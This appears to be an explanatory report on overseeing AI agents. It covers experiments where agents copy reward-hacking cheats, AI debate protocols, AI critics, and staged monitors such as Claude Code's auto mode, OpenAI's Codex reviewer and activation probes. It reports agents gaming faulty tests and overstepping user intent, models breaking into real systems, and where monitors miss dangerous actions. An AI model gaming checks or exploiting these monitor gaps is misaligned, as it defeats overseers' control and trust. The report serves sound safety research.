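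Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so the smaller fine would only have taken back the saving. By the deterrence formula, no chance of detection would be high enough to deter anyone. The models that started breaking the rule behaved as the formula predicts for someone who cares only about money. The others had been following the rule for some other reason, and a weak penalty didn't change that. Telling a company's AI agent about rare checks and small penalties can therefore be worse than just giving it the rule.

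News of an actual penalty had a stronger effect. With a softer wording of the rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Compliance rose to 92% when its instructions included news that another company had recently been fined.

### Rejecting a cheat doesn't stop others from copying it

Agents that work in teams can also see each other's cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code that handled the test as a special case, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work that labelled each piece as accepted or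 rejected.

These results come from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
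| An accepted cheat | 94% to 96% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, which is several times the rate for agents working alone. The note about the audit was the closest thing to a deterrent in these experiments, but two thirds of the agents that read it still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. One is that an accepted label may work as permission, since agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. The other is that the record shows agents a method that works, and they can still see it when it is labeled rejected. The deterrence formula suggests a further reason. In most of the experiments, the automatic labels also rejected honest code because it failed the faulty test, so an agent caught cheating was no worse off than an honest one. The same was true of the caught cheats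 that scored 0.5 in Li and colleagues' training runs.

The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Of the agents whose first record had been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%).

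By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The rates in ordinary work could be much lower, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem that no agent could complete honestly.

If agents do copy each other in ordinary work, a spot check that finds a cheat may come too late to stop it spreading. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and says researchers still need to test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record helps. Warnings from honest teammates helped a lot if they came early. When the record didn't label the cheat, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if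 the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

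## Can a second AI point to the claim that needs checking?

A reviewer can ask a second AI to attack the first one's answer and then check whatever the two disagree about, instead of ranking claims or picking them at random. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. One AI defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The other picks a claim it says is false, and the defender then breaks that claim down further. They continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict decides which AI wins.

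*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a codebase, and a second AI claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which uses a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the version in use doesn't match the documentation. A person can now settle the debate by checking the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

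Researchers mostly study debate as a way to train AI systems, with a reward for the winner. But debate also narrows a dispute to particular claims, which can help a reviewer decide where to use strong checks.

### One claim out of 1,024

Suppose an answer is true only if two smaller claims are both true, each of those depends on two smaller ones in the same way, and so on for ten levels. At the bottom are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, each small enough for a person to judge. One of them is false, so the answer is false.

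The challenger picks the half of the argument that contains the false claim, and does the same at each later step. The first choice leaves 512 of the 1,024 final claims, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. The person judges that claim, finds it false and rejects the answer. If the answer had been true, all 1,024 claims would have been true, and the defender would have won whatever the challenger picked.

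This depends on a challenger that can tell where the flaw is:

| Chance of picking the right half at each level | Chance of reaching the false claim |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% |

A challenger that guesses is no better than one spot check, but a challenger that is right 90% of the time is still useful because the person can repeat the debate. Seven debates would have a 95% chance of reaching the false claim at least once, if the challenger's mistakes vary from one debate to the next.

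The person also has to agree with how the defender splits each claim. The hospital's AI system might argue that the new supplier is better because it is cheaper and delivers overnight. Both claims could be true, but the hospital still shouldn't switch if the supplier has no licence. In the example above, the person would therefore have to look at up to ten splits as well as the final claim.

Even so, the judge has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the defender writes out the result of every step in a calculation made of simple yes-or-no operations, and the challenger points to one step. The judge reads which step it is, its two inputs and its result, which takes

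log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits.

That is 13 bits for 1,024 steps and 33 for about a billion. The proof assumes both debaters are all-powerful, so the challenger can always find an error if there is one.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Real AI systems have limited computing power, but in the original theory an honest debater could need computing power that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version in which an honest debater needs only slightly more than the task itself requires. The defender writes out its whole argument, the challenger names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

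Their main result is that the number of human judgements doesn't have to grow with the length of the argument. To check a long legal contract, for example, a person would judge a small, fixed number of sentences instead of reading all of it. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. But the result has several conditions:

- The defender must write out the argument in full, in steps that people could have checked if they had enough time.
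- Both debaters must be able to predict how a person would judge any step.
- Each side must be able to question separate copies of the other that can't communicate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.
- A person must always give the same answer to the same question. If people's answers vary, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to that variation.

The last condition matters because many steps depend on opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and the challenger objects. The defender has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. The judge then asks many people. If the share who agree is close enough to 75%, the defender wins.

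Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes that their effect is limited by a number, K. If the chance that people say yes changes by at most ε on every question, the chance of reaching the final answer must change by less than K × ε. The number of human judgements then grows with K². If K stays the same as arguments get longer, so does the number of judgements. In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps, and the method would need more judgements than checking every step once. For an argument with 10,000 steps, K has to be well below 100 for the method to save judgements.

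A fixed number of judgements can also be very large. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, because it tests the defender's estimate to within a sixth of a percentage point. These numbers were presumably chosen to make the proof convenient, and a practical version could probably use far fewer judgements. The protocol also guarantees that the honest side wins only 60% of debates, so the judge has to hold several and accept the majority result.

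Polling more people doesn't help if most of them would make the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions rather than just variable.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be far too long for an AI to write in a form people could check, even when a form another AI could check is short. The debaters then have to go back to splitting claims during the debate, expanding only the part in dispute.

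### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness in splitting claims this way. They had people act as debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

For example, a dishonest defender might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, which no publicly known method can find in a reasonable time. The defender splits the roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The challenger knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess, and the defender splits the chosen range again. After about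 1,000 rounds, the person checks a single number and finds that it isn't a factor, so the defender wins.

In this case, the quick test would give the judge the right answer without a debate. Most arguments have no such test. A challenger can say there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest challenger could say the same about a correct argument.

The other ways of choosing claims don't help much either. In the argument with 1,024 final claims, every one is load-bearing, so a dependency graph wouldn't show which to check. If no claim looks more suspect than the rest, ranking them by expected gain leaves all 1,024 tied. Five random checks would find the false claim about 0.5% of the time.

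### Making the defender find the error

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied with prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger no longer has to locate the flaw. Each round works like this:

1. The defender, called the prover, splits the disputed claim into smaller ones.
2. The challenger, called the estimator, states how likely each of these is to be true.
3. The prover picks one where it thinks the estimate is wrong, and has to say whether the estimate is too high or too low.
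4. The debate moves on to that claim. In the last round, a person judges it.

The prover scores points when it correctly predicts the direction of an error, and larger errors are worth more. It can also score if the estimates in one round don't fit those in the round before.

Suppose one of the 1,024 final claims is false and neither side can identify it. The estimator rates the answer as false and gives each half a 50% chance of containing the false claim, each quarter a 25% chance, and so on. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by challenging them. The estimator gives the one remaining claim a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The person will probably find that the claim is true, but the estimate was off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover scores almost nothing, whereas under the original rules the prover would probably have won.

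An honest prover would have the same trouble. If all 1,024 claims were true, the estimator could give the same numbers and be off by the same 0.1 points. The scores would hardly differ between a true answer and a false one, so it would take on the order of a thousand debates to tell them apart.

The method therefore works well only for arguments that can survive some errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number ρ (rho). If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. When a conclusion needs all of its claims to be true, ρ is the number of claims.

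Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them did. At least one sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If the errors could fall on any of the favourable studies, each would need a 25% chance of being wrong before the conclusion was certain to fail. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

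An honest prover can win if its argument is stable and made of claims it can answer correctly. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting good arguments. The guarantee for the estimator also has a drawback, since the bound on the estimator's computing grows about eightfold with each extra piece a claim is split into.

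The theory is still changing. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from how the first version defined stability. For mathematics, where one wrong step usually invalidates a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters supply proofs that Lean can check, and keeping debate for claims that depend on judgement.

### Random checks on a stable argument

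If the argument is stable, a challenger can pick claims at random and doesn't need to estimate probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that most of 99 papers support some conclusion. Suppose the defender says that 66 of them do. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support the conclusion, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has about a one in four chance of exposing an error.

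If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, it could be wrong about just one, and checking one of those 50 at random would have a 2% chance of finding the error. Li and colleagues therefore let the challenger win by showing that the argument is too sensitive. Otherwise the challenger picks a claim at random, with the claims that matter most more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that claim.

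With d levels, a debate has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of exposing a false answer. Suppose each claim depends on 99 others and ρ is 4. Two levels contain 9,801 final claims, but each debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing a false answer, so 47 debates would expose it at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions.

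For the 1,024 claims that must all be true, ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so this method saves nothing. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask. Deciding correctly 90% of the time would take at least 820 judgements, counting both the judge's and any the challenger needs. This limit doesn't apply to a challenger that can spot the flaw in some other way.

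The hospital can use this when it asks for a report. Suppose the AI system says that the new supplier is reliable because ten of 15 other hospitals have had no late deliveries from it. If most of the 15 had in fact had late deliveries, the report would be wrong about at least three of those ten. Five phone calls to hospitals chosen at random from the ten would expose an error 92% of the time. If the report had listed only eight of the 15, it could be wrong about just one, and five calls would find that error 63% of the time. So it makes sense to ask for more independent pieces of evidence than an important conclusion strictly needs.

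One false claim doesn't make such a conclusion false. If nine of the 15 hospitals had no late deliveries, that would still be a majority. The debate rules would make the defender lose anyway, because an honest debater is supposed to get every claim right. A reviewer who finds an honest mistake should make more calls before rejecting the report.

### Do AI critics find real flaws?

How useful a second AI is depends on whether it can find errors in difficult work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of long answers in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other subjects. Experts had confirmed that the reasoning in each answer was correct or identified what was wrong with it. For the science collection, experts prepared a correct solution and a flawed one for each of 191 graduate-level questions, trying to make the flaws subtle enough to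 fool a non-expert with internet access.

An earlier version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reports how often models caught flawed answers and how often they wrongly flagged correct ones. These are the results for two OpenAI models:

| Type of problem | Flaws caught, o3-mini | False alarms, o3-mini | Flaws caught, GPT-4o | False alarms, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 95.8% | 44.5% | 74.9% | 34.1% |
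| Mathematics and related subjects | 98.9% | 23.2% | 82.2% | 28.9% |
| Medicine | 78.1% | 0% | 47.8% | 1.6% |
| Programming | 97.8% | 3.5% | 57.9% | 17.5% |

On the medical questions, a single clinician caught 44% of the flawed answers and wrongly flagged 8% of the correct ones. An earlier GPT-4 model had answered most of these questions incorrectly, so they were harder than usual.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Half of the science solutions were flawed. If only 5% were, o3-mini would flag about 471 of 1,000 solutions at these rates, only 48 of them flawed. For programming, it would flag about 82, 49 of them flawed. A reviewer could realistically follow up the programming flags, but following up the science flags would mean checking almost half of the solutions.

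It is also easier to tell that an answer is wrong than to find the error. The challenger in doubly-efficient debate has to name the faulty step, and Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this with newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. They compared the error that a model named in each flawed solution with the one that experts had identified. The best model matched the experts on 69% of the science solutions, 87% of the mathematical ones and 80% of the medical ones, where a single clinician matched them on 34%. The science figure may be too low, because o3 matched the experts on only 79% of these even when it could see the correct solution and knew which one was flawed.

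Models did much worse when the conclusion was right but the reasoning wasn't. In one test, they read arguments that correctly stated whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time, and human programmers 26%. A critic may therefore miss faulty reasoning behind a correct decision, which matters if someone reuses that reasoning later.

The models in both versions date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. People or models planted many of the errors, and another AI model judged whether each description matched the experts'. Errors from a system trying to deceive its reviewers could be harder to find. The hospital could test its own critic by planting known errors in old reports and counting how many the critic finds. Without such a test, the reviewer can't tell how much to rely on the critic when it finds nothing.

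### Debates with human judges

Two recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be the wrong one. In both, people's accuracy improved with debate but not with the adviser.

| Study | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology claims | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

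The COVID-19 results come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), whose judges included people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who were sceptical of it. The others come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements on subjects such as supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

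An opponent may help because it supplies objections that people tend to miss when they research an AI's answer alone. But the second study's gain is less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the subject, which is why accuracy was so low before the debate. Going by the percentages, there were probably about 92 judges, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing.

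The judges' confidence was a useful signal of whether they were right. Across everyone who judged a debate on their own or before a group discussion, 61% of answers were right. Answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A reviewer could accept those verdicts more readily and save strong checks for the rest, although one in four of the high-confidence verdicts would still be wrong.

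These experiments don't test the step-by-step narrowing in the theory, because the judges read a whole debate and chose a side. Carro and colleagues also describe mixed results in earlier work. Debate has helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Without such an advantage, it hasn't consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly. In one 2026 experiment, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

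Replacing the human judge with an AI would make debate much cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help AI judges. When the models were not assigned a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, so it was more accurate when asked the question directly than when it judged a debate.

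## How does selective checking work with a continuous monitor?

Debates, expert inspections and phone calls to regulators take too much effort to use on everything an AI system does, so companies that run AI systems at scale usually check in stages. A cheap monitor checks every output or action, a more expensive model examines what the monitor flags, and people review whatever the second model can't clear.

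With two automated stages, the average cost per item is

c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the escalation rate, the share of items that the first stage passes on. Suppose the first check costs 0.1 cents and the second costs 2 cents. If the first passes on 5% of items, the average cost is 0.2 cents, a tenth of what it would cost to run the second check on everything. People soon become the main expense. If a person then spends a dollar's worth of time on 1% of all items, that adds a full cent per item, five times the cost of both automated stages.

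The second stage can clear the first stage's false alarms, so the first stage can flag many actions. But the second stage can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed. If the first stage catches 90% of dangerous actions and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches 81%, and even a perfect second stage would only raise that to 90%.

Anthropic ran into this limit in 2026, when it searched its records for cybersecurity tests in which a model had broken into real computer systems. It first scanned about 141,000 records in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of records with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January, that it did not find until August. Reading the 141,000 records more carefully would not have uncovered that incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million records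 in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million records, or 1.9%, for review. In the second, Claude reviewed those records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the setting that lets Claude Code act without asking the user each time, begins by sorting actions into three groups. Anthropic described the design in March 2026:

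- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

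The classifier first decides quickly whether to block, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model reviews the same material, reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. The second review reuses most of the computation from the first.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the session. A false alarm therefore usually causes one retry instead of an interruption.

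The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward approving an action. When Anthropic later tried its monitors on the first three incidents it had found, those that read the models' reasoning would have missed one, because the reasoning led them to treat the target as a simulation. But hiding the explanations isn't a complete solution, since auto mode's classifiers would also have stopped only two of the three.

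Anthropic measured the errors at each stage on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses, because it cleared some dangerous actions that the fast filter had flagged.

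In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR", and Claude might overwrite the shared history of the code, which the request didn't mention. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

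### What happens to 100,000 actions?

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, and 100 of them are dangerous. Applying the rates for real actions gives these results:

| Stage | Actions flagged | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | 100 in 100,000 (0.1%) | 0 |
| After the fast filter | 8,585 | 93 (1.1%) | 7 |
| After the reasoning stage | 483 | 83 (17%) | 17 |

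The system catches about 83 dangerous actions, misses 17 and raises 400 false alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it raises almost five false alarms for every dangerous action it catches, because harmless actions are so much more common.

Still, about one in six of the 483 flagged actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 actions overall. People tend to miss rare errors, so the monitor may make reviewers more accurate as well as saving them time.

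Human reviewers can also mistakenly dismiss a monitor's correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged flawed training tasks. Reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, and those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

The figures for the 100,000 actions are only a rough guide, because the two rates come from different datasets. The false-alarm rate comes from ordinary work by Anthropic's staff. The miss rate comes from 52 actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Those might also be harder for a classifier to spot. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 11% of the commands in Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous.

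The figure of 100 dangerous actions is also an assumption. If there were ten, the system would catch about eight and still raise 400 false alarms, so only about one flag in 50 would be right.

### Looking for the 17 misses

The company might try to find out what its monitor misses by auditing actions that it let through. In the example, 99,517 actions went through and 17 of them were dangerous. If reviewers audited 500 at random, they would find

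500 × 17 ÷ 99,517 ≈ 0.09

misses on average. They would find none at all about 92% of the time. That result would tell them very little, because even if the monitor had missed all 100 dangerous actions, 500 audits would still turn up nothing about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 17, reviewers would need to audit about 16,000 actions.

They would do better to audit actions on which the two stages disagreed. The reasoning stage cleared about 8,100 actions that the fast filter had flagged, including about ten of the 17 misses. Auditing 500 of these actions would find 0.64 misses on average, more than seven times as many. But these audits would never find the other seven misses, because the fast filter didn't flag them.

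Planted test cases let the company estimate the monitor's miss rate even though real dangerous actions are rare. If it feeds the monitor 100 dangerous actions in a setting where none of them can do harm, and 17 get through, the miss rate for actions like those is probably between 11% and 26%. The company can repeat the test whenever the monitor or the agent changes.

A planted test covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. Anthropic acknowledged that, before the break-ins, it had never tested its models with a cybersecurity exercise that contained mixed evidence about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted targets. It has since added such a test.

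Incident reports from users, staff and outsiders can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Each report can also become a new test case, as happened with Anthropic's 52 overstepping actions. But people report only what they notice, so a lack of reports doesn't show that the monitor is working.

### Monitors at OpenAI

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of auto mode. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without needing permission. A second model reviews any request to act outside the sandbox.

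In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

The reviewing model denied 90.3% of artificial test actions where an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of those where an agent followed certain kinds of malicious instructions from elsewhere. These results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which came from real actions. Trębacz and colleagues also note that the reviewing model is never shown what Codex does inside the sandbox. The sandbox is in effect the first stage, so the reviewing model can't prevent harm that is possible inside it.

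OpenAI has a separate monitor that checks its internal coding agents after they have acted. In 2026 it covered 99.9% of their traffic and used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, to read everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. This must cost far more than a small classifier, but a company with enough computing power may accept that to get a more capable first stage. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and others they hadn't. Catching what employees report is a useful minimum standard, but it doesn't show what share of cases the monitor misses.

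### Reusing the model's own computing

A first stage can need almost no extra computation if it reuses work that the AI system has already done. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from these activations, without running a second language model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a probe to help stop Claude from giving people information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared four systems, counting a serious failure when a tester found a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

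| System | Cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious failures per million test attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The formula for average compute explains most of the difference between the last two rows. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The average is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.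 Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

Part of the earlier saving came from using a newer classifier. Replacing the single classifier with it would have cut compute to a third, even without a first stage. The failure rates are also uncertain, since the last one comes from a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. The refusal rate can't be read as a false-alarm rate, because nobody reports how many of the refused requests were harmful. Still, the probe system used much less compute, with no sign of becoming less reliable.

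Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a similar method for requests to help with hacking. Their system accepts a request if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. This is much like the two-threshold policy for accepting, rejecting or checking claims. The combination had a lower error score than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss, because harmful requests are very rare. The margins of error were wide, so the improvement in accuracy is much less certain than the reduction in cost.

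The paper also describes a version that sends 8% of requests to the language model. By the cost formula, that version should cost about a twelfth as much as using the language model every time, not a fiftieth. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures may describe different settings, or the requests sent on may have been shorter than average.

Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of input. One probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of harmful requests in short prompts and 88% in very long ones. A new design, also trained without long prompts, missed 9% and 3%. Kramár and colleagues found that no single design did best on every kind of input. A company that tests its monitor only on short prompts could badly misjudge how it will perform.

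### Monitoring for high stakes

A monitor can also look for high stakes instead of misbehaviour. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). A conversation can be high-stakes even if every statement in it is true, so this is closer to finding load-bearing claims than to finding suspect ones.

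The probes used about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is good enough to use alone. The probe caught many more high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, which might be acceptable for a first stage if the second stage uses little enough compute.

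McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending the conversations with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model and averaging its score with the probe's. For the same amount of computing, this did better than the probe or the language model alone, probably because the two made different mistakes. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, as judged by another model, GPT-4o. High-stakes conversations would probably be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

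### Where to set the alarm

A monitor scores each action, and whoever runs it decides how high a score should raise an alarm. Choosing a monitor by how well it ranks actions can be misleading. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that scored an agent's harmful attempt higher than a harmless one 92% of the time. But when the threshold was set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt.

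A monitor can rank a dangerous action above a harmless one 94% of the time and still catch no dangerous actions when only 5% false alarms are allowed. Suppose 6% of harmless actions score higher than every dangerous one, and the other 94% score lower than all the dangerous ones. A threshold that flags only 5% of harmless actions has to be above every dangerous action's score.

Thresholds can also give more false alarms in use than in testing. In the same set of tests, thresholds set to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20.0%. The agent was a small model, and there were 38 harmful cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had set as the minimum for a firm conclusion. The complete failure wasn't typical, since monitors in two other settings caught 64% and 72% of harmful cases with the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

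Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless examples. To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent examples, none of which sets off the alarm. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no alarms in 59 examples would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A limit of 0.4% would require about 750 examples. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent examples, too few even for a 10% limit, so the method did not set a threshold.

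False alarms add up over a long task, as errors do over a long report. At auto mode's rate of 0.4% per action, a session in which the classifier judges 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. Auto mode can tolerate this because the agent usually tries something else. A monitor that ended the session at the first alarm would wrongly stop more than half of such sessions.

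### Honest mistakes can look normal

Most of these monitors look for signs that an agent is doing something dangerous or forbidden, and an honest mistake may show no such signs. Suppose the hospital's AI system misreads the new supplier's licence and then places an order that the purchasing manager has authorised. The system hasn't hidden anything, broken any rules or gone beyond its instructions. A monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour could work as designed and still approve every step, even though the supplier has no licence for the drug.

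A mistake can also occur in an action the monitor doesn't check. If Claude Code writes the hospital's ordering software and makes it read "10 boxes" as "100 boxes", the error is in a project file, which auto mode lets Claude edit without consulting the classifier. Auto mode was designed on the assumption that someone will review the code later, so the hospital has to make sure that review happens.

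A monitor that judges the quality of the work can catch some of these mistakes. OpenAI has an AI reviewer read every pull request inside the company, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain when it should make a comment. The expected benefit is

P(right) × saving − cost of verifying − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct warning saves a developer 60 minutes, checking any warning takes five, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The warning is worth giving if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If it concerns a spelling mistake and would save the developer only two minutes, it isn't worth giving even if it is certain to be right.

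OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss more errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Anthropic made the opposite tradeoff with auto mode's fast filter, which sends its flags to another model instead of a person.

Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% for comments on code written by people. These percentages suggest that many comments are useful, but they don't measure how many errors the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

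The hospital could likewise have a second model check every report for mistakes, but both models could make the same mistake. The hospital still needs to call the regulator, because the decision depends on the licence even if nothing about the licence looks wrong.

### A combined rule

Checks based on stakes, suspicion and chance catch different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. One way to do this is:

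1. Run a strong check on every claim or action whose failure would cost more than a fixed amount, whatever its score.
2. Run a strong check on anything else that the monitor flags.
3. Run strong checks on a random share of what remains.
4. If the share of items that the monitor flags moves outside its normal range, make more random checks until someone finds out why.

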